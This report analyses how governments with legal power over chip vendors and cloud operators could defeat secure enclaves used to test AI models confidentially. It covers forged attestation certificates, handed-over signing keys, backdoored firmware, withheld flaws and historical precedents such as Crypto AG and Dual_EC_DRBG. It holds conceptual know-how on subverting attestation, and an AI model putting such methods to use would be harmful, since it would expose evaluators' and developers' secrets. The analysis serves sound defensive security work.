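# Legal Power over Chip Vendors and Cloud Operators as a Risk to Trust in Secure Enclaves

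## How an enclave proves what it is running, and whose signature that proof rests on

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs in it. Chip makers sell enclaves mainly for cloud servers, where customers run their programs on someone else's machines. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but without an enclave, a cloud operator can read data from the machine's memory while the processor is working on it. An enclave keeps its memory encrypted too. The processor decrypts data as it comes in and encrypts it again before writing it back.

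A remote customer cannot see what an enclave is running, so the hardware issues an attestation, a signed report of the enclave's chip, firmware and code, and the customer checks the signature. Firmware is the low-level software inside a chip, and it runs only if the vendor has signed it. The attestation's signature leads back to the company that made the chip. For the enclaves in which people now test AI models, that company is usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and the leading clouds that rent them out belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All six companies are American, so how far a foreign government or company can rely on an enclave depends partly on what American law could make them do.

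### Why outsiders test models in enclaves

Until recently, an outside test of a closed AI model required one side to take a risk. Either the developer handed over the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and hoped that nobody copied them, or the evaluator sent its questions to the developer's servers and hoped that they never turned up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer to honor them.

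When Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Other governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments.

An enclave lets both sides put their secrets into a machine that neither can look into. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed safety audits on this pattern, with the attested results going into a public registry. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial in 2024, in which the non-profit worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They ran GPT-2, an openly available model, against five rows of a biology dataset, so no real secrets were at risk.

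*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets, on behalf of Google DeepMind. Google loaded its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave in its own cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, brought prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their prompts from Google.

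Singapore's test comes close to the case where the legal question matters most. Suppose an American developer lets a foreign evaluator, such as another country's safety institute, test its model. The enclave runs in an American company's cloud, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. In Singapore's test, Google was both the developer and the cloud operator. Here they are separate companies, which is better for the evaluator because the company being tested does not run the machine. But the developer, the cloud operator and both chip vendors share a home state (the state whose law governs a company because it is incorporated or headquartered there), while the evaluator has a different one.

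Four things are at stake in this arrangement:

- Secrecy of the weights, which matters most to the developer.
- Secrecy of the test questions. Some of these, such as prompts about biological weapons, would be sensitive even if no model ever trained on them.
- Truth of the results. The scores have to come from the model and the test named on the label, and not from a tamer model that someone swapped in for the occasion.
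- Continued access, so that the evaluator can repeat the test when the model changes.

An enclave can protect confidentiality and integrity, but not availability. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), reminds cloud customers that anyone who controls the host machine can shut it down. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the ability to shut down the machine is the only special privilege of the party that rents it.

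### From the code to the vendor's root key

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, traces the proof on Google's cloud for the same pair of chips as in the example. The proof starts in the factory, where Intel burns two secrets into each processor. One is a provisioning key, which Intel also keeps in its own secure hardware vault. The other is a sealing key, which exists only in the chip.

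When the evaluator's virtual machine starts, the processor measures it by computing a hash of the first software to load. The hash is a short string that works as a fingerprint, because any change to the software changes the string. That software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and each layer does the same for the one above it, ideally up to the program that runs the model. Intel's technology for whole virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), records these hashes in special registers.

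The evaluator then asks for a report and sends a random number with the request. The report contains the fingerprints, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The random number shows that nobody recorded the report earlier on an honest machine. The public key lets the evaluator open an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave.

At first the report is valid only on the machine that made it. A small Intel-signed program outside the virtual machine, the quoting enclave, turns it into something that an outsider can check by signing it with an attestation key. But an unknown key proves nothing, so another key has to vouch for it, and another for that one. This series of signed statements is the certificate chain:

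Intel's root key → Intel's intermediate key → the chip's certification key → the attestation key → the report

The evaluator needs only Intel's root certificate in advance. If every signature in the chain back to that certificate is valid, the report came from either a genuine Intel chip or someone able to sign as one.

A genuine chip can still run firmware with known vulnerabilities. Intel therefore issues a separate certificate for each patch level of a processor. It also publishes signed data on the state of its platforms and lists of revoked certificates. The evaluator fetches all this from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service and can reject any machine below a version it has chosen. A data centre can use Intel's software to keep local copies, so that attestation does not need a live connection to Intel's servers. These copies go out of date if Intel stops supplying new ones.

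The NVIDIA accelerator has its own identity and certificate chain. In CENSUS's test, software in the virtual machine collected the H100's measurements and sent them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returned its findings in a signed token. Intel's combined check of processor and accelerator did not work on Google's cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks by hand. It put the fingerprint of a server certificate into the Intel report, then fetched the NVIDIA token over a connection that used the same certificate. The NVIDIA report covers the accelerator's firmware but not the driver, which runs on the processor, loads this firmware and sets up the encrypted link to the accelerator. A malicious driver could undermine that link, so the evaluator has to establish the driver's integrity through the Intel half of the proof.

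The developer waits until this point to release the key that decrypts the weights, and the evaluator waits until then to send its questions. They wait because the enclave's starting code is not encrypted, so anyone who handles it could read a secret stored there. Many customers leave their keys with the cloud operator's own key service in the meantime, and ANSSI observes that these customers are back to trusting the operator.

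### What the evaluator still has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. ANSSI divides it into a manufacturer's part (the processor and its firmware) and a user's part (the code that runs on top). The division is less clear in practice, because cloud operators often insert their own start-up software into the user's part.

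A fingerprint shows that a particular piece of software is running, but not what that software does. To find out, the evaluator needs the source code and a reproducible build, which is a way of compiling the source that gives everyone an identical program with an identical fingerprint. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the industry body Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software, and concedes that an opaque hash is of no significant use against this.

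Outsiders have been able to rebuild only some of this software. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got a match. In April 2025 it found no way to do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machine, so it could not check that module's fingerprint against source code. The Gemini test also had gaps higher in the software stack. Google publishes the source of the operating system used in the test, but Trask and colleagues report that outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because private signing keys go into them. Part of the code that ran Gemini was also proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it, which AVERI knew when it accepted the set-up.

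The processor's microcode and security firmware sit below all of that, and they are closed. Trask and colleagues accept that users must trust the vendor for these, but offer two reassurances. The firmware's version is bound into the key that signs the report, so a machine cannot pass off old firmware as new. The firmware is also the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use it to single out a victim. Both points are good against a cloud operator but weaker against the vendor, since the firmware is the same for everyone only as long as the vendor signs no other firmware.

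Someone must also check the attestation. This can be done by a verification service, an online service that reports whether attestations are valid. Intel says the checker can be the cloud provider, the application vendor, an independent service, or the customer using Intel's software library. Its example of an independent service is its own Trust Authority, which is independent of the cloud operator, but using it means that Intel both signs the attestation and checks it.

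Cloud operators often hold this position themselves. In the Gemini test, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the enclaves offered by Microsoft, Amazon and Google and found that all three companies keep control of critical parts of the trusted software. Microsoft's verification service runs in its own enclave, but the service is closed-source, and customers can compare its fingerprint only with a value that Microsoft supplies. Amazon lets customers verify reports themselves, but it uses a closed-source tool to modify their operating system images before launch.

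The evaluator in the example can avoid some of this dependence by checking the signatures on its own computers, accepting only code that it has rebuilt, and holding its own keys. The proof then no longer depends on the cloud operator's verdict, though it still depends on Intel and NVIDIA.

### What the vendors keep after the sale

Buyers of enclaves depend on the vendor after the sale much more than buyers of ordinary processors do, because an enclave's proofs rely on keys, certificates and firmware that the vendor still controls.

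| Vendor | Online services | What the vendor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Provisioning Certification Service, Registration Service, Trust Authority | The root key, a provisioning key for each processor, certificates for each patch level, revocation lists, microcode and the TDX module |
| AMD | Key Distribution System | The root key, certificates for report-signing keys, the seeds of some of those keys, microcode and security firmware |
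| NVIDIA | Remote Attestation Service | The certificate authority for its accelerators, the service's verdict on their measurements, and their firmware |

Vendors need some of these powers for security, because they have to be able to issue patches and revoke chips whose keys have leaked. Intel's services, for example, refuse requests from revoked processors.

For servers with several processors, Intel's documentation describes two policies. If the operator registers the server directly, Intel stores the platform's root keys. If the operator uses the certification service, Intel derives the public key it needs and immediately discards the root keys. A flag in the certificate shows which policy applies. An evaluator could therefore reject machines whose root keys Intel stores, but would have to trust Intel to delete the others.

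AMD's chain is structured much like Intel's, with AMD's root key at the top, but it differs in the key that signs the report. That key can come from secrets unique to the chip or from a seed that AMD maintains for each enrolled cloud company. The seeded key lets customers' workloads move between machines. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Amazon's enclaves use the seeded key. AMD would not need to extract anything from a chip to sign a report for them, because it already holds the seed.

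Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify a key can in principle produce valid reports of any content without possessing the chip. CENSUS similarly found that Intel could re-sign attestation keys without breaking the chain. It advised customers to check the measurements themselves and not rely solely on a verification service's result. This helps against a careless or dishonest service, but it would not expose a forged report, which would contain whatever measurements the forger wanted the customer to see.

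### Whom an enclave is built to stop

ANSSI sorts the possible attackers into four classes:

- A tenant, meaning another customer on the same physical machine.
- A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee of the cloud operator, who controls the software around the enclave.
- A physical attacker with access to the server itself, which may be the cloud company.
- The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, able to obtain the private keys in the hardware. ANSSI puts in this class attackers with "a very high power to coerce suppliers".

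Vendors design enclaves to protect against tenants and administrators. They exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and ANSSI notes that manufacturer and supply-chain attackers, including states, are also out of scope. The agency is doubtful even about the protection that is in scope, and advises against relying on enclaves in the cloud of a provider that may be hostile. Independent researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves by technical means in the ten years the technology has existed.

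A government with legal power over these companies can belong to several classes of attacker at once. If it can direct the cloud operator, it gains the capabilities of an administrator and of a physical attacker. If it can direct Intel, it gains the capabilities of the manufacturer, against which the design offers no defence. Consistent with this, Intel advertises that TDX customers can exclude the cloud platform's firmware, software, devices and operators from the trusted computing base, but does not offer to exclude Intel itself.

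According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), users of current enclaves have to assume that the manufacturer designed the chip as it claims, built it to that design, let no one learn the root secret during production, and does not know the attestation keys. AMD's seeded keys appear to violate the last assumption by design.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the hardware maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, and that a user who thinks they have too little incentive to do so can have very high confidence in the result. This is persuasive for commercial motives, because Intel would gain little by helping a cloud company steal a customer's test questions and would put its whole server business at risk. But a legal order does not depend on the recipient's incentives. In the example, a government with authority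 over both Intel and the cloud operator could give each its own instructions, and the two companies would not need to speak to each other.

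## What a state could make a chip vendor or cloud operator do

To get past an enclave, a government would need help from the companies behind it. It could have the vendor certify a key that belongs to no genuine enclave, hand over its signing keys, or sign altered firmware. It could have a verification service return a false result, or have a cloud operator let agents into the server room. It could also ask a company that knows of a flaw not to disclose it.

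| Act | Who must cooperate | What is lost | Can it target one customer? | Does it expose past sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a key that belongs to no genuine enclave | The chip vendor, and someone able to steer the customer to the fake | Weights, questions, truth of results | Yes | No |
| Hand over signing keys | The chip vendor, once | Weights, questions, truth of results | Yes, repeatedly and without the vendor's knowledge | No |
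| Make a verification service give a false answer | Whoever runs the service | Weights, questions, truth of results, but only for customers who rely on the service | Yes | No |
| Sign altered firmware | The chip vendor, and whoever loads it on the machine | Weights, questions, truth of results | Yes, with a special build | Only data still stored on the machine |
| Keep quiet about a known flaw | The vendor, or anyone else who knows | Depends on the flaw; at worst weights, questions and truth of results | The silence affects everyone, but an attacker can choose a target | Yes, if someone was already using the flaw |
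| Give physical access to a machine | The cloud operator or the host state | Weights and questions, and truth of results if the attacker extracts the chip's keys | Yes | Only data still stored on the machine |

All six are ways of spying or deceiving, and none cuts off the customer's access. They work best when the customer notices nothing and keeps using the service.

### Passing off a fake enclave as a real one

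A false attestation is a validly signed report that misdescribes the machine or the code. The most direct way to get one is for an agency to create a key on an ordinary server and have Intel certify it as if it belonged to a real chip. The server can then sign a report containing the fingerprints the evaluator expects, and every signature in the certificate chain back to Intel's root certificate will be valid. Intel would need no new equipment, because its services already certify keys.

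In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) find nothing in the design of secure enclaves to prevent a spy agency and a manufacturer from issuing valid attestations together. They add that the agency could bring a fake enclave into a network, perhaps undetected, but could not necessarily decrypt the contents of an enclave that is already running.

A real enclave keeps the private half of its connection key in its memory, which the processor encrypts with a key it generates. Intel supplies neither key, so certifying a third key on another server does not expose either of them.

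A fake enclave is therefore useful only for sessions that start after it exists, and only if the customer connects to it. The developer then releases the key to the weights, and the evaluator sends its questions, to a machine whose owner can read everything on it. The owner can also make the machine return any scores they like. An evaluator who returns each time the model changes has to check a new attestation each time, and every visit is another chance to direct the evaluator to the fake.

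If the vendor handed over its signing keys, the government could do all this as often as it liked without asking again. How much it gained would depend on which keys it received. Intel's root key would let the government certify any number of fake enclaves. One of AMD's seeds would let it sign reports for one cloud company's machines. A firmware-signing key would let it sign firmware that genuine chips accept.

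None of these keys decrypts old traffic. Intel's stored provisioning keys also would not open data that a chip had sealed, since the sealing key exists only in the chip. But after the vendor hands over a signing key, it has no record of what the government signs with it, so an uneasy employee or a later inquiry would find little evidence.

A false answer from a verification service deceives only customers who rely on it without checking for themselves. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post by a Google engineer who works on enclaves, explains how little some of these services checked when the post appeared. Intel's service confirmed that a report came from a genuine TDX machine at a certain patch level, but did not check the other measurements. Microsoft's service also confirmed that the report was genuine, then returned measurements for the customer to compare with known good values. If a government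 had ordered the service to falsify its answers, the customer would be comparing fabricated measurements.

The service can usually identify which customer sent a request, so it could return a false result to one customer and correct results to the rest. An evaluator that checks the signatures itself avoids this problem, but could still be deceived by a false certificate.

### Getting into a real enclave

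A state could make a chip vendor alter its firmware so that the chip leaks the contents of a genuine enclave. A backdoor in the firmware or hardware could expose a user's data without affecting anything that attestation measures, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024). Intel's attestation reports identify microcode by a version number, not a hash, so Intel could give an altered build the same number as the ordinary one.

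In a data centre, the cloud operator also has to load the build on the right machine. If the vendor sent the build to every customer, researchers could compare it with the previous release. A build for one machine avoids this, but it still carries the vendor's signature, so a leaked copy would prove that the vendor had signed it.

A government could also ask a cloud operator to change the start-up firmware it puts into customers' virtual machines. This firmware does affect the fingerprint, so customers who supplied their own would notice a substitution. The Google engineer recalls that Microsoft once offered customers the option to supply their own firmware in a private preview, but too few wanted to maintain it.

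Altered firmware installed after a session ends cannot read that session's memory, but data left on disk is less safe. Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, lets newer firmware rebuild the storage keys of earlier versions so that customers do not lose their data with every patch. Firmware with a backdoor could use the same feature to decrypt older data.

A vendor could also put the weakness into the chip itself. The transparency paper reports no known scalable way to check that a chip matches its published design. But a chip takes years to develop and goes to thousands of customers, so this would suit a government with a long-term plan better than one that wants a particular evaluator's questions next month. The weakness might also be added without the company's knowledge. Bellemare quotes a warning that a single malicious employee is enough to compromise a component used in many products.

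Keeping quiet about a flaw is probably the easiest of the six acts to hide, because vendors routinely do it for good reasons and a government would only have to ask them to do it for longer. Vendors keep a vulnerability secret until a patch is ready, and partners who hear of it early agree to do the same.

A state can gain as much from some flaws as from a handover of keys. Allen and colleagues cite ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let an attacker extract secrets from running enclaves and forge attestations using software alone. A vendor that kept such a flaw secret would leave all its customers exposed, including its home state's banks and ministries. That risk gives governments a reason to hesitate before demanding such secrecy, though it has not always stopped them.

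Outsiders can rarely establish who knew of a flaw and when. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recalls Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known of the bug for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers that procedure biased towards secrecy.

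Gaining physical access to the machines doesn't require the vendor's help. The cloud operator can let someone into the building, and so can the police of the host state, where the machines are located. Vendors have made such access more useful by giving up some protection for speed. The memory encryption in Intel's original enclaves also protected against tampering. As Allen and colleagues explain, server chips now use a faster method that can handle terabytes of memory but turns identical data into identical ciphertext. The TEE.Fail attack exploits this by tapping the connection between processor and memory.

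A cloud operator needs to extract the secrets of only one machine. The Google engineer points out that the operator decides where each job runs, so it can send a targeted customer's jobs to that machine. This is plausible, since Google itself once found a way to steal a chip's secrets.

### Why one state over both companies is worse

If the US government had Intel's help but not the cloud operator's, it could get a false certificate, but the evaluator would still connect to a real enclave at an address the operator controls. The government would have to break into the network and divert the connection, which is difficult and might leave traces. Altered firmware has the same problem, because somebody has to install it.

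A government that has the cloud operator's help but not Intel's can put the evaluator's job on any machine it chooses. But the chip will not sign a false report or run firmware that Intel has not signed, so the government still needs an unpatched flaw or a laboratory attack on the hardware.

A state that can compel both companies faces neither obstacle. It can have Intel certify a key and the cloud operator direct the evaluator to the server that holds it, or have Intel sign a special build and the operator load it on one machine. Neither method requires anyone to break a security protection. Intel's staff are asked to certify a key and the cloud operator's staff to place a job. Both requests look routine, and neither group can tell the overall purpose from its own part.

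In the earlier example, the foreign evaluator could restore the first obstacle by choosing a cloud operator outside American jurisdiction, though Intel and NVIDIA could still sign whatever they were told to. States can also exert pressure by means other than formal jurisdiction. The Google engineer says attacking one's own customers makes no business sense "unless compelled at gunpoint", and says this happened to colleagues in Russia.

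### The precedent of web certificates

The idea of forcing a company to certify something false is older than cloud enclaves. Soghoian and Stamm's *Certified Lies* (2010) described a "compelled certificate creation attack". When a browser shows a site as secure, it relies on a signed statement from a certificate authority, a company that has checked who runs the site. In the attack, a government orders an authority in its own country to skip the check and certify a key that the government holds. Its agents can then intercept the connection between the user and the site without triggering a browser warning.

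When Soghoian and Stamm wrote, Microsoft's software trusted 264 root authorities, Apple's 166 and Firefox 144. Any of them could certify any site, so users had to trust the government of every country with an authority on the list. Soghoian and Stamm expected governments to prefer an intermediate certificate to one for a single site, because they could reuse it indefinitely without the authority's help or knowledge. A government that made a vendor hand over its signing keys could likewise keep using them without the vendor's help or knowledge.

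Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this, but they found an Arizona company, Packet Forensics, selling a small interception device to governments. Users could load it with keys obtained "potentially by court order," according to its brochure. Soghoian and Stamm were unsure whether an American court could order a certificate authority to lie. The later disputes over Lavabit's email keys and the FBI's demand for altered iPhone software involved related powers.

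False certificates are known to work. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for Google and other sites. In an investigation for the Dutch government, the security company Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had connected through the false Google certificate. Users would have had the same experience if a legal order, rather than a break-in, had produced the certificates.

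Much of this also applies to enclaves. In both cases, a company vouches for a key, and an attacker needs a valid signature on a false statement and must get between the customer and the real machine. Either kind of false certificate also leaves evidence, because anyone who obtains a copy can trace the signature to its source.

Soghoian and Stamm's scenarios also help show whose secrets are at risk. They thought it unlikely that the US government would use a false certificate to spy on a customer of an American bank, since it could order the bank to hand over the records. A more likely target was a Chinese executive using a Chinese bank whose certificate came from an American authority, because the US government might want the records without China finding out.

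An American developer is like the American bank, because the US government can go to it directly for its weights. A foreign safety institute is closer to the Chinese bank. An ordinary American demand can't reach its questions, but their protection depends on an American company's signature. The same would be true of the weights of a European or Asian developer that put them in an enclave in an American cloud.

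The analogy between Intel and a website certificate authority fails in some respects. Hundreds of authorities in dozens of countries could certify a false website, but only Intel can certify an Intel chip. This difference favors the evaluator, because far fewer governments are in a position to use the attack. However, Intel also designs the processor and signs its firmware, while a certificate authority only vouches for a key. A government directing Intel could therefore compromise genuine enclaves as well as certify fake ones.

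The remedies are also weaker for enclaves than for web certificates. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it soon went bankrupt, but an evaluator cannot stop trusting Intel and keep using Intel's chips. Soghoian and Stamm wrote a browser add-on that warned users when a site's new certificate came from a different country than the old one. It could not detect an attack if the genuine certificate also came from the spying state, as is always the case for an Intel enclave when that state is the United States. The web has since gained public logs of certificates, which attestation mostly lacks.

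### What intelligence agencies have done before

Nobody has publicly documented a vendor issuing a false attestation for a government. The best evidence of what states might do comes from three older operations against security products other than enclaves.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported from internal CIA and German histories that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged its machines to read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

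Crypto AG is the strongest evidence that a state will corrupt a security vendor's products and keep doing so for decades. The company sold secure cipher machines to some governments and rigged ones to others. An enclave vendor could likewise target a single customer with a special firmware build. Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know about the rigging, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and interrogated during nine months in custody.

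The case is weaker evidence about legal power, because the CIA owned Crypto AG and did not need to order it to do anything. It also shows that looking only at a company's home state is not enough, since customers chose Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral.

The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG was in a published standard. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and Dual_EC_DRBG was one of the generators that NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2006. It keeps a secret number *s* and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it calculates *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates *sP* and takes the next value of *s* from the result.

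Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, then multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the result gives the next secret number and therefore all later output, which still looks random to anyone without *d*.

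In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard. That December Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's software libraries. RSA denied ever entering a contract with the intention of weakening its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has published *d* or proved that the NSA has it.

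If Menn's account is right, a government can get what it wants from a vendor through an ordinary commercial contract, even if the vendor doesn't understand what it is agreeing to. The technique would also damage an enclave more than most of the acts in the table, because an enclave uses random numbers to make its connection key. If the processor's generator were predictable, someone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could later work out the key and read past sessions.

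A weakness made for one state can end up serving another. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the same generator in its firewalls with its own *Q*. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

The third operation needed no help from the vendor. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document about intercepting network equipment on its way to customers. NSA staff took the equipment to a secret site, installed implants, repackaged it and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a box marked Cisco, and Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama to protest.

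The NSA has altered hardware meant for particular customers without the maker's consent. This precedent applies only partly to cloud enclaves, because cloud companies buy servers in bulk and a shipment does not reveal which evaluator will use which machine. A safety institute that ordered its own server would be easier to single out. Firmware signatures would hinder an implant that tried to replace the chip's software, but might not hinder extra hardware placed between the processor and the memory.

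### Breaking the signatures without the vendor

A state that could break the signature scheme could certify fake enclaves without Intel's help or any legal power over Intel. Digital signatures are secure only because nobody can work out the private key from the public one, and Intel publishes its public root key in its root certificate. Calculating the matching private key once would be enough for every chip under that root.

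This possibility became more pressing on 2 December 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks the same day to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

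Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed three days later that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

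Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, makes the most detailed public guess in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones, but had not listed the older RSA method as a concern. Valsorda concluded from this that the widely used 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

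None of the public statements mentions attestation, and it would be wrong to assume that the discoveries affect it. If Valsorda is right, though, the consequences would differ by vendor. Intel's published format for TDX reports uses P-256 signatures, while AMD and NVIDIA sign theirs with P-384, which Valsorda thinks might work as a stopgap. In the example, the Intel half of the proof would then be the weak one. Valsorda reads the official wording to mean that an attack may still be barely practical and very expensive. That would rule out most attackers, but a state might pay for an attack on a vendor's root key.

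Past sessions could also be at risk. Many encrypted connections use 256-bit curves to agree on a key, and Valsorda warns that recorded traffic without quantum-resistant protection might become readable much sooner than expected. A state that had recorded an evaluator's connection could then read the test questions without forging anything.

British officials know more than the public about a newly discovered encryption threat. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the affected algorithms. He did not expect that criminals could use it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. A safety institute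 in a country without such a channel cannot yet find out whether the signatures it relies on are affected.

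## Which states have legal power over which firms

A government can compel a company only if it has some legal power over it. For the companies behind an enclave, that power can rest on four grounds:

- Where the company is based. Its home state can summon its directors and prosecute those who disobey, wherever the company keeps its machines.
- Where the machines stand. The host state can send police into the data centre and give orders to the people who work there.
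- Who owns or controls the company. A state with no authority over a foreign subsidiary can order the parent company to make the subsidiary act.
- Where the technology came from. American export rules, for example, still apply to many chips after a foreign customer has bought them, and the customer keeps needing the maker's patches and certificates.

If the foreign evaluator in the example is a safety institute in Singapore and the enclave runs in Virginia, all four grounds give the United States legal power.

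Adding a state with power over the test is much easier than removing one. Moving the enclave to a data centre in Singapore, for example, would put the building within reach of Singapore's police, but the developer, the cloud operator, Intel and NVIDIA would still be American. If the operator set up a Singaporean subsidiary, the subsidiary would have to obey Singaporean law, but the American parent could still give it instructions. If a Singaporean company without American owners ran the machine, the US government would lose its direct power over the operator, but not over Intel and NVIDIA.

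Singapore also has power over its own institute. It could order the staff to reveal what they had learned about the model, but they never hold the weights, so they could hand over only test results.

### Who makes and runs the hardware

| Company | Home state | Part in an enclave | Other states with some power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States | Processors, root key, firmware | Ireland and Israel, where it has factories |
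| AMD | United States | Processors, root key, firmware | Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes most of its chips |
| NVIDIA | United States | Accelerators, root key, firmware | Taiwan, for the same reason |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Data centres, start-up software, verification services | Every country where they have data centres |
| Arm | United Kingdom | Processor designs that other companies license | Japan, home of its majority owner SoftBank |
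| Hygon | China | Processors, root key, firmware | United States, because its design descends from AMD's |
| Huawei | China | Processors and accelerators | United Kingdom, because its processors build on Arm's technology |

The three American cloud companies have 70% of the European market, according to Philippe Latombe, who chaired a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He gave the figure at a hearing on 13 May 2026, where all three testified under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

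The state that matters most for a false attestation is the one where the root key's holder is based. Arm has designed an enclave technology, but the companies that build chips from its designs install their own keys. A British order to Arm could weaken a future design, but it could not get a false attestation signed under an existing Amazon processor's certificate chain.

AMD licensed a processor design to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, and Hygon's chips are derived from that design. Hygon certifies its own chips, so the US government could not get a false Hygon certificate from AMD. But AMD might still know of flaws in the parts of the design that Hygon inherited.

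TSMC makes the NVIDIA accelerators used in the Gemini test but does not sign their firmware. Taiwan could stop the supply of chips, or in theory order TSMC to alter them, though it could hardly target one evaluator this way.

A company's home state may also need the help of employees abroad. Julien Lépine of Amazon's cloud business told the French inquiry that the company does part of the design work in Germany for Nitro, the system that keeps its own operators away from customers' data. If a secret American order required changes to Nitro, some of the engineers able to make them might be subject to German law.

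### The US government as an Intel shareholder

The US government has owned part of Intel since August 2025. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), it took about 10% of the company's stock in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The rest came from Secure Enclave, a military programme that funds chip production for the Defense Department and is unrelated to the enclaves this report covers.

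The holding is 433.3 million shares. They were worth about $24 billion in early November 2026, down from $61 billion at Intel's record share price in June, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*.

The US government's shares in Intel carry few rights. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement that the government gets no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel* adds that the government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51%.

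Owning shares in Intel does not entitle the US government to see the company's signing keys or instruct its engineers. The government has legal power over Intel because Intel is an American company, and it would have the same power if it sold every share.

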